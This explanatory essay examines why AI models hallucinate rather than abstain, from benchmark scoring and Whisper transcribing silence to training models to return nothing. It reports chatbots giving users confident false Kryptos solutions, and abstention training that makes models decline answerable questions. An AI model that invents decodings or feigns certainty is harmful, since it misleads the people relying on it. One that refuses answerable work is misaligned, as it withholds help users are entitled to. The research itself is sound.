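Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but its instructions may rank such a reply below an answer with factual errors. Developers choose and adjust models partly by these scores, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests help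 keep models guessing.

This is mainly an argument about incentives, and the survey of benchmarks doesn't measure how much those incentives affect any particular model. The number-series experiment fits the argument reasonably well, since four of the five models gave far fewer false rules once the prompt made "random" an acceptable answer.

Adding message-free inputs to a test that marks answers only right or wrong would change which guess scores best, but guessing would still score better than admitting uncertainty. Suppose half the inputs are random strings and "no message" is the correct answer for them. When a model can't read an input, the chance that the input is random is at least one half, so "no message" scores at least half a point on average, while "I can't tell" scores nothing. Training a model to do well on this test would probably make it invent fewer decodings but mistake more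 real messages for noise.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is right 95% of the time gains half a point per answer, one that is right 90% of the time breaks even, and one that is right 80% of the time loses a point.

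The model with the 200 noise verdicts would earn 180 points for the right ones and lose 9 × 20 = 180 for the wrong ones. It would have scored the same by abstaining every time, although its stated confidence of 95% implied a gain of 100 points. The best threshold depends on how much harm the errors do, but Kalai and colleagues think that stating almost any threshold is better than leaving out how mistakes will be scored.

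Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of this idea on recent models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models 4,326 factual questions and also tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question under ordinary grading and with a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 point.

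| | Ordinary grading | Ordinary grading, answering twice | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, answering twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Answering twice lowered every model's score under ordinary grading but raised it when grading deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected answering twice.

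The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Models from the second half of 2025 were therefore still badly overconfident, even when the prompt explained the scoring of mistakes. The questions were about facts, so the results may not carry over to strings.

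### From classifying statements to producing them

Grading can explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors arise earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that this training tends to produce false statements even if the text contains none.

Their proof links producing true statements to recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It assigns a probability to every statement, so one can count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

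model's error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The model's error rate is the share of its output that is false. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would make it match the training text better.

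The proof covers both kinds of misclassification. A false statement is classified as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so a misclassified one's share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement because the model gives it too low a probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, statements below the threshold must also make up about 30% of the model's output. Very little of that can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

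Birthdays are a good example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text doesn't give someone's birthday, no classifier can identify it better than chance, and a model that imitates confident statements about birthdays will nearly always get it wrong.

### Decrypting without the key

Kalai and colleagues apply the same result to ciphers in an appendix. The prompt is "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the encrypted form of a message picked at random from |M| messages. In the training text, the correct message always follows the prompt. The classifier must tell correct pairs of message and ciphertext from mismatched ones, and anyone who could do this without the key would have found a weakness in the cipher.

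They measure how well a classifier does by a number β. A classifier that β-breaks the cipher is wrong at most (1 − β)/2 of the time, so β = 0.02 means being right at least 51% of the time. If the classifier built from the language model does worse than that, the model gives a false decryption with a probability of at least

1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ.

The term has a 2 in it because two replies are valid, the correct message and "I don't know". If the messages are all possible five-letter strings, |M| is 11,881,376 and the term is negligible. With β = 0.02 and δ close to zero, at least about 98% of the model's replies are false decryptions. The model would do the same with dice rolls written in the same form, because it can't tell them from ciphertext.

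The result assumes that the model has no key and can't break the cipher, and that all messages are equally likely, so no guess is better than another. With real messages, a model that always answered HELLO would sometimes be right, though HELLO would still be an invented decoding. The result also assumes that the training text always contains an answer to the question, and that the model imitates this text closely enough to keep δ small.

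A model that always replies "I don't know" breaks the last of these assumptions. All of its output is above the threshold, but the training text never contains that reply, so δ is 1. The lower limit on false decryptions is then negative, so it doesn't constrain the model. If the training text answered such prompts with "I can't read this without the key", a model could imitate it perfectly and make no errors.

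Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never makes false statements must be miscalibrated. Their measure of calibration, δ, compares a model's output with its training text rather than its stated confidence with the truth. A model that says it is 99% sure it can't decrypt h, and is right 99% of the time, is well calibrated in the sense that matters to a user. They also say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had only pretraining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never produce a false decryption.

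### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Later training could in principle teach a model when to abstain, but training for reasoning seems to have made several models worse at it. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and its developers at Meta tested 20 models on it. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary information. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones, which might leave only "How much money does she have left?"

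The researchers compared two reasoning models, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason and the Qwen-based s1.1, with the versions that had not received the extra reasoning training. With that training, abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average. It also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention did not change on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

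The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and the judge matched human labels 88% of the time. But other evidence points the same way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers seven reasoning models on two benchmarks. The models did worse at abstaining than at answering, by a wider margin than the ordinary versions of the same models. They also reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

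In the number-series experiment, by contrast, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave fewer false rules than GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Those weren't matched pairs, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. The effect of reasoning may also depend on what the input contains. When a model tests a proposed rule against five numbers, more reasoning gives it more chances to notice that the rule fails, but reasoning can't recover information that a tester has deleted from a problem. A string to decode could resemble either case, depending on whether the model can check its reading against the string.

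*AbstentionBench* also examined the text that reasoning models write before their final answer. The models often expressed doubt there but still gave a definite answer. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

### Signals inside the model

If a model's reasoning contains doubts that its answer leaves out, its internal activity may contain them too. Liu and colleagues tested this on five open reasoning models, using mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems.

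Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activity for 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, and tested them on new problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was above 80% for most models, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the information was available inside the model even when the answer didn't reflect it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* likewise reports separate signals for recognising a problem and admitting it.

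In another test, Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had repeated its reasoning until it reached the length limit, it could correctly abstain when interrupted at some earlier point. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the question reveals that the problem is flawed.

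Liu and colleagues monitored the signal during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the signal suggested that a problem was unanswerable. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose to 61–78%, while accuracy on answerable ones changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) studied models that read text in pictures and videos, where a model might misread a speed limit of 50 as 60. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on each layer of the model, and the probes from the five best layers voted on whether to trust the answer. Across four benchmarks and two models, this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining more often than the other methods, beating the best of them by 7.6%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain mostly failed, and one of the two almost never said it.

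The probes were less reliable on other kinds of pictures. When Yao and colleagues trained them on one benchmark and tested them on the others, the voting probes often did worse than a training-free method that asks the model the same question five times and compares the answers letter by letter.

Another of their tests used nearly message-free inputs. They covered the text in some pictures with white boxes and applied probes trained only on ordinary pictures. The probes made the right choice about 83% of the time across this and three other kinds of disruption. But a model will get most questions about covered text wrong, so a probe that always abstained might have done just as well.

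Yao and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, which can justify "I can't tell", while Liu and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the problem has an answer, which is closer to a verdict of "no message". Neither study tested random strings or ciphertext. A probe might well find signs that a string is damaged English or an encoding the model has partly recognised. It could not separate AES ciphertext from dice rolls, because the model computes its internal activity from the bytes alone, and these look random in both cases.

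## Training a model to return nothing

Training might stop a model from inventing decodings of AES ciphertext and dice rolls, even if the model can't tell them apart. The best evidence on whether this works comes from speech recognition. If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty, so a tester can count every word the model outputs as an invention.

Most of this research is on Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers. Its decoder works like a language model, predicting each piece of the transcript from those numbers and the text so far. The decoder also estimates the probability that the recording contains no speech. By default, the software discards a transcript if this probability is high and the decoder's confidence in its text is low.

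### "Thanks for watching"

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 audio files without speech. Most were short YouTube clips from the AudioSet collection. They used the collections' labels to remove anything with voices, and left out all music because the labels didn't reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. They added 9,301 files of artificial noise or pure silence.

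Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. The ten most common outputs accounted for half. Less common ones included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "I'm not sure what I'm doing here".

These phrases probably come from video subtitles. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the transcripts by hand. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that silence, noise or music in such material may come with arbitrary text. Whisper may therefore have learned to output what subtitlers write when nobody is speaking.

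Some outputs, such as "meow", reflect the sound, but many don't. When Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. At each length, less than a third of the outputs matched the text Whisper had produced for the original file.

Published rates also depend on what counts as output. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips, but it produced some output, sometimes only a full stop, for all 42. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

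### Newer audio models

Chat models that accept sound have the same problem. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 192 recordings of noise to 11 models and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of the models, including GPT-4o Audio (6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2%), gave an acceptable answer less than 9% of the time. For one recording, GPT-4o Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and Gemini answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie."

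The question implies that there is a speaker, much as the prompts in the cipher benchmarks implied that there was a message. The low scores may also include some harmless replies, since Zhao and colleagues list one model's "I don't know" among the errors. The eleventh model, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but it responded to the same recording by saying it had no access to it. If its other replies were similar, the score is not evidence that it noticed there was no speech.

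*MECAT* (Niu, Wang et al., 2026) compared how 17 models described the speech in two silent clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro correctly reported that there was none. The newer Gemini 3 Flash described a man speaking in one clip and a man counting "uno, dos, tres" in the other. Gemini 3 Pro got one clip right but reported a "dramatic monologue" in the other, although it had the best score of the 17 for describing real speech. This shows that a model can describe real speech very well and still invent speech in a silent clip, but two clips are far too few to show that Google's models got worse at this.

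### Checking for speech first

Detecting speech and transcribing it are separate tasks, like detecting hidden data and reading it, so a separate program can do the detecting. Barański and colleagues tested this approach on spoken sentences with noise or other sounds added before or after them. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

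Whisper's word error rate was 105% because it added so many words. When a speech detector called Silero first cut out the parts without speech, the rate fell to 8%. Deleting repeated text and a list of commonly invented phrases on its own lowered the rate from 105% to 17%. Using both methods lowered it to 6.5%.

The list can't include "thank you", Whisper's most common invention, because people often say it. Barański and colleagues report that no inventions remained after they applied the list, but they had used the same list to detect inventions, so that result was guaranteed.

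Speech detectors make mistakes too. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which a later version of Silero was right on only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds. They wanted Whisper itself to return nothing when a clip contains no speech.

### Changing the recognizer

The simplest way to train a model to return nothing is to put examples of silence into the training data. Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition*, trained Whisper further on more than 50,000 hours of Swedish. Their data cleaning would have removed every passage without speech, so they included 100 hours of such passages with empty transcripts. They suspected that Whisper invents text because it has seen too few examples where the right output is nothing. Their best model had a word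 error rate 47% lower than OpenAI's on Swedish, but they tested it only on speech, so their results don't show whether the 100 hours, less than 0.2% of the total, reduced the amount of text it invents.

Zolkepli describes a related problem with models that learn from Whisper's transcripts. Developers usually filter out Whisper's invented sentences before training the new model. This makes the data cleaner but leaves almost no examples of recordings that should have an empty transcript.

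Wang and colleagues changed only a small part of Whisper. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, which select the information that the model uses at each step. They switched the heads off one at a time and ran Whisper on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noises. They then retrained the three heads that contributed most to the invented text, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts.

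| | City noises with any output | Word error rate on clear English speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | 99.97% | 2.1% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder made Whisper write almost nothing when given noise, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, the same as that of a model that never writes anything.

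Retraining three heads did far less damage. But the 15.5% figure may slightly overstate how well this worked, because Wang and colleagues used the same city noises to choose the heads, decide how long to train and measure the result. They also tested a different kind of recognizer, which labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank. Without special training, it produced output for only 13.5% of the clips.

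Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, did no retraining at all. They recorded the decoder's internal activity on non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text, and on others for which it correctly returned nothing. They then found the main directions in which the two sets differed. If h is the list of numbers that describes the decoder's state and b is one of these directions, scaled to length one, the method replaces h with

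h − α(h · b)b.

At α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along b. The change raises Whisper's own estimate that there is no speech, so the software discards more transcripts. One version applies the change to every recording. The other applies it only if Whisper's original estimate was at least 5%. For large-v3, the results were:

| | City noises with output | Word error rate on clear English speech | Speech clips discarded |
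|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Change always applied | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Change applied when silence is suspected | 2.7% | 6.2% | 2.9% |

The original model's 76.1% is lower than the 99.97% in Wang and colleagues' study partly because it counts only transcripts that survive Whisper's filter.

A separate speech detector did nearly as well. Across three collections of sounds, it left invented text in 5.2% of clips, compared with 4.1% for the more selective version of the change, and the detector discarded no speech. The main advantage of changing Whisper's activity is that it needs no second program.

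Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful passages and flagging them for another attempt or a human check. The system would then abstain instead of wrongly labeling speech as noise, so a listener could still recover the speech.

Aparin and colleagues also adjusted Whisper's internal activity, but they worked in the encoder and used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Mai and colleagues used to change how language models judged coincidences. The share of non-speech clips for which Whisper produced output fell from 87% to 27%. On one set of recordings, the word error rate in English rose from 5.8% to 8.7%, while the character error rate in Chinese rose from 9% to 60%, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the damage. The autoencoder had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

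### Quiet or mute?

Zolkepli measured both kinds of error on the same models. The test for missed speech used computer-generated voices to say the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", in 83 languages. A model that has learned never to write these phrases will do badly on this test.

The comparison included two Malay versions of Whisper from a developer called Mesolitica, which had added non-speech audio to their training.

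| | Words on room tone | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The Malay version of turbo wrote the least of any model on non-speech, but it also recovered far fewer spoken phrases than the original. It returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeats a word or sound. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less in general, not to detect silence.

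Silence training can't fully explain the missed phrases. The Malay version of large-v2 produced far more text from noise, yet it recovered even fewer phrases. Both models had specialised in Malay and become much worse at most other languages. Since the phrases are in 83 languages, some of the loss must come from forgetting those languages.

Zolkepli's own training experiment is better evidence, because it changed only one thing. The full mix had 59,028 clips. Empty transcripts accompanied 27,868 of them, including environmental sounds, music, room tone and real recordings on which Whisper had invented words. Another 8,315 contained Malay speech or repeated sounds. The remaining 22,845 were computer-generated recordings of the invented phrases, with correct transcripts. The model was therefore trained to output "thank you for watching" when a voice said it and an empty transcript when there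 was only music.

Zolkepli trained large-v3 twice with each of 33 combinations of settings, once with the spoken phrases and once without. Including the phrases reduced the number of words the model produced for real voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and increased the share of spoken phrases recovered in 32. The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best.

| | Words on real voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
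|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Trained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Trained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

On room tone, the best model wrote words for 1 of the 42 clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%).

This pair is one of the two exceptions in which the model trained without spoken phrases wrote words for fewer of the voice-free recordings, partly because it transcribed less overall. In the other, the model trained without the phrases wrote words for only 7% of the voice-free recordings but also recovered only 29% of the spoken phrases.

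The best model still writes words for nearly half of the real voice-free recordings. Its English word error rate is also slightly above 4.0%, Zolkepli's limit for a usable model. In all 30 pairs where both models met that limit, the one trained with the phrases wrote words less often on voice-free recordings.

The experiment can't show that the particular phrases mattered, because removing them also raised the share of empty transcripts from 47% to 77%. 22,845 clips of ordinary speech in many languages might have helped as much. Zolkepli thinks the method works by changing this balance.

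Zolkepli also found that models still often wrote words for voice-free recordings when only their attention layers were adjusted. With the spoken phrases included, they did so for at least 76% of the recordings. Also adjusting the feed-forward layers, which process the result of each attention step, lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Calm-Whisper, where retraining three attention heads was enough, but the two studies used different training data and test recordings.

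### Why the worse models had the lower loss

Developers usually monitor training by the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct output. In Zolkepli's experiment, the median final loss was 0.32 for models trained without spoken phrases and 0.62 for those trained with them. Both medians exclude the few runs that changed every part of the model. Choosing models by training loss would have favored those that missed more speech.

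The reason is that empty transcripts are easy to predict. The model has to produce only the marker that ends the text, whereas a spoken sentence requires it to get many pieces right. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on clips with empty transcripts and 1.1 on the others. If 77% of the clips have empty transcripts, its overall loss is

0.77 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 1.1 = 0.33.

If only 47% do, the same model has a loss of 0.63. (Real training averages over pieces of text instead of clips, which changes the numbers but not the direction of the difference.) The comparison mostly measures how many empty transcripts each mix contains. To compare the models fairly, a developer has to test them on the same recordings and report results for speech and non-speech separately.

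### Teaching text models to decline

Training a text model to abstain can also make it decline questions that have answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gives models 1,000 questions, along with retrieved documents to help answer them. A small model trained with a method called Trust-Align abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A larger model trained the same way attempted 42.7%, while every other model in the comparison attempted at least 78.7%.

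The percentages imply that about 700 of the questions had answers and 300 didn't. The training therefore stopped the small model from answering about 160 unanswerable questions, but it also made the model decline at least 240 additional answerable ones.

The small model was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. On the answerable questions it skipped, the other models were right 65.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions, so the skipped ones were barely harder. When the small model answered, it was about as accurate as before training (52.2% against 50.3%).

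More balanced training may reduce this problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes how to train a small model to say "I don't know" and explain what information is missing. The first stage used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions so that the model wouldn't favour one kind of reply. In *DeclineCraft*'s comparison, this training also made the model more reluctant to answer, but it still attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions. The balance may have helped, although the two methods differ in other ways.

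Training can also make a model worse at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, this happened after a training stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

### Silent recordings and random strings

Anyone can check a recording labeled silent by listening to it. Listeners may miss a faint voice, but they can replay the clip if they disagree. Inspecting a string can't confirm that it contains no message, because good ciphertext looks random and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that a long string follows no hidden rule.

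A trainer can instead use a record of a string's origin to label it, as speech researchers do with some recordings. Barański and colleagues generated their noise and silence files, and Zolkepli made 42 clips of room tone, one for each combination of six noise levels and seven lengths. The record of how these files were made is better evidence for their labels than a listener's opinion.

A model can learn the wrong distinction from correct labels. Suppose every random string in the training data is 64 hexadecimal digits long, and every message is in ordinary letters. A model could get all the examples right by treating hexadecimal as noise. It would then dismiss 48 45 4C 4C 4F, which is HELLO in ASCII. A good random generator leaves no usable pattern in the digits, but the length, alphabet and layout of the strings can still reveal the label.

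Zolkepli's mix removes one such clue, because the same phrase can be invented or correctly transcribed. But nearly all the spoken phrases have computer-generated voices, which is another clue. Zolkepli acknowledges that the model may have learned something about the voice generator as well as the phrases. The test phrases came from the same process, so part of the rise from 69.8% to 82.7% may reflect familiarity with those voices.

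The results on real speech in 58 languages partly support this suspicion, because the best model made more errors there than the original model. But the model trained without the spoken phrases did much worse still, so training on the artificial voices must have helped with real speech too.

Testing only on generated inputs can also make a model look better than it is. Zolkepli's best model wrote words for 2.4% of the generated room-tone clips but 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings. The real recordings were harder partly because Zolkepli had selected them for causing Whisper to invent words. Still, a developer who tested only on the room-tone clips might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

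Aparin and colleagues tested how well a signal learned from one collection of sounds works on another. They trained probes to predict from the encoder's activity whether Whisper would write text for a non-speech clip. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a clip with invented text above a clip without any, so guessing gives 0.5. For the small version of Whisper, probes trained on the MUSAN collection averaged 0.75 on other MUSAN clips, but only 0.46 on WHAM!, a collection of background noise. Training on three collections together instead of MUSAN alone raised the average from 0.57 to 0.71 on UrbanSound8K, which none of the probes had trained on.

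Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had more success. The directions they found using one collection of sounds also worked on two others without adjustment, though this was a fairly easy test because all three collections draw on the same website, Freesound. For text models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention training did not carry over well to other subjects and models.

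A silent recording is silent for every listener, but whether a ciphertext seems like noise depends on who is trying to solve it. Random bytes can stay labeled as noise indefinitely, but if a text got that label because it was too hard for the current model, the label may become wrong when the model improves. If a trainer had labeled Maskey and colleagues' RSA texts as noise because the models of the time couldn't read them, later models trained on those labels would be learning to give up on a cipher they could break.

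## The costs of a false noise verdict and of an invented decoding

Training can make a model more likely to return nothing, but the model then usually misses some real speech or messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model gives an input a probability p of holding a recoverable message, and the probability is calibrated. A user who treats the input as a message when there is none wastes some effort, at a cost of C(false alarm). A user who treats it as noise when there is a message loses the message, at a cost of C(miss). On average, treating the input as a message costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and treating it as noise costs p × C(miss). The first is cheaper when

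p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a user should investigate a string when its chance of holding a message is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the harms are reversed, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Two users can therefore agree that a string has a 30% chance of holding a message, but the first should investigate it and the second should discard it.

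The same rule applies to weak flags. In the collection where 1 file in 10,000 held hidden data, a flagged file had only a 0.9% chance of holding any. Examining it makes sense only if missing a message is more than about 111 times as bad as examining a file for nothing. That could be true in a murder investigation, but probably not in a survey of auction pictures.

Abstention gives the user a third option, asking someone else. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 9, and asking an expert who is always right has a loss of 0.3. If p is the probability that the input contains a message, treating it as noise has an expected loss of 9p and treating it as a message has an expected loss of 1 − p. Asking the expert is therefore the best choice when p is between about 3% and 70%, and "I can't tell" is a useful reply in that range. If asking the expert has a loss above 0.9, it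 is never the best choice, and the user should treat the input as a message only when p is above the 10% threshold.

### Flagging a message and reading it

Offering a reading of a message requires much stronger support than flagging that an input may contain one. A flag depends on the probability that there is a message at all, while a reading depends on the probability that the proposed text is the right one. Schmeh's 24-letter Playfair ciphertext was certain to contain a message, but the average reading in Bean and Helm's top 2,000 had only a one in 2,000 chance of being right.

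A false flag makes somebody examine an input for nothing. After an invented decoding, the user may act on the text, repeat it to other people and stop looking. If the input does hold a message, it then goes unread because people think they already have it.

A solver can also offer a reading without vouching for it. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026), researchers working on a long-standing puzzle used a language model to help divide a decrypted stream of letters into words. The result looks like a medieval Czech prayer. The researchers call it a "candidate reading" and say that a definitive solution needs specialists in Czech and related languages. If the reading is wrong, the specialists will have lost some time, but historians will not have recorded it as fact.

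### The emails to Jim Sanborn

The only doubt about Kryptos was what its messages said. Sanborn installed the copper sculpture, which carries four encrypted messages, at CIA headquarters in 1990. Codebreakers read the first three during the 1990s, but the fourth, a 97-letter message known as K4, went unsolved for 35 years.

Sanborn received so many wrong solutions that he began charging $50 to review each one. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Convinced Idiots They Cracked the Code on a Sculpture*, citing an interview Sanborn gave to *Wired*, reports that submissions rose noticeably in 2025. Many people had given the code to a chatbot and believed the answer, and Sanborn said they were "totally convinced that they cracked Kryptos during breakfast".

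One of them wrote, "I'm just a vet…Cracked it in days with Grok 3", referring to xAI's chatbot. Another claimed to have done in three hours what the NSA could not do in 35 years. Sanborn said none of the chatbot solutions came close.

The fee should discourage people who doubt their own solutions. For someone who thinks solving Kryptos would be worth $5,000 to them, paying $50 makes sense only if they think their solution has more than a 1% chance of being right. But the chatbots had removed that doubt, and people who feel certain will happily pay $50. The fee gave Sanborn some compensation for checking solutions, but it could not filter out the people whom a chatbot had misled most thoroughly.

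A chatbot could also make a wrong solution look better than it was. Sanborn had already released two clues, BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, which cover 24 of the 97 letters. Any invented solution can include them, so their presence is no evidence that the other 73 letters are correct.

Sanborn then decided to auction the answer, which the auction house expected to sell for $300,000 to $500,000. According to Briefly's *Inside the Messy, Accidental Kryptos Reveal*, he hoped that the buyer would take over vetting solutions. Two journalists, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, noticed in the auction listing that the Smithsonian Institution held Sanborn's "coding charts". Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA's Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* reports that Byrne photographed the papers, and that Kobek later realised some taped-together scraps contained the plaintext of K4. They emailed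 it to Sanborn on 3 September 2025. He confirmed that it was correct and explained that he had put the scraps in the archive by mistake.

The journalists agreed to keep the text secret, and Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked* noted in 2026 that the public still knew neither the text nor how it was encrypted.

Kobek and Byrne had the right text without deciphering anything. Their evidence was where the text came from, as it was for the curve seeds. Sanborn could recognise the text at once because he had written it, but other people need to see how the letters on the sculpture lead to it. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large group of Kryptos enthusiasts, told Scientific American that if people can't show a method, "they just get booed out of the room". The rule is harsh on lucky guessers, but it makes the person with the claim do most of the work, where otherwise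 Sanborn would have to check every claim.

### A diplomatic letter with no author to ask

Most old ciphers have no living author who can reject a wrong reading. On 20 February 1808, John Armstrong, an American diplomat in Paris, sent a coded letter to James Madison. *We have a winner in the Armstrong Madison encrypted letter contest* (AFIO, May 2025) announced that a member of AFIO, an American association of former intelligence officers, had decrypted it. The text is a complaint about French treatment of American ships.

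AFIO backed the reading with five checks. The sentences were grammatical and sounded right for the period, the subject matched Armstrong's other letters, frequent codes stood for common words, the language flowed naturally, and the unread codes were in unimportant places. Most of these checks test only the Friedmans' first condition, that the text makes sense.

The published code table suggests that the reading fails their second condition, that the key allows only one result. It lists more than 50 codes for a message of 60 words, with three codes each for "have" and "to". A solver who may choose a new word for nearly every code has much the same freedom as Gord Young had with the pigeon's message. A long table is not a mistake in itself, however, because a real diplomatic codebook can have a separate code for every word.

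Five months later, Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025) listed the letter as one that "remains to be solved", and the editor of Madison's papers was still asking codebreakers for help. So the announcement had done little harm. If the editor had accepted the text, it could have entered the standard edition of Madison's papers, and historians would have quoted it without checking the codes. AFIO doesn't mention a chatbot, and people were making this mistake long before chatbots existed.

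### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Cryptiana is the website of Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who has collected historical ciphers for decades and keeps a well-known list of unsolved ones. In October 2026 he told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026)). Some hard ones remained because models had less related material to draw on. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself was excited but uneasy at how easy it had seemed.

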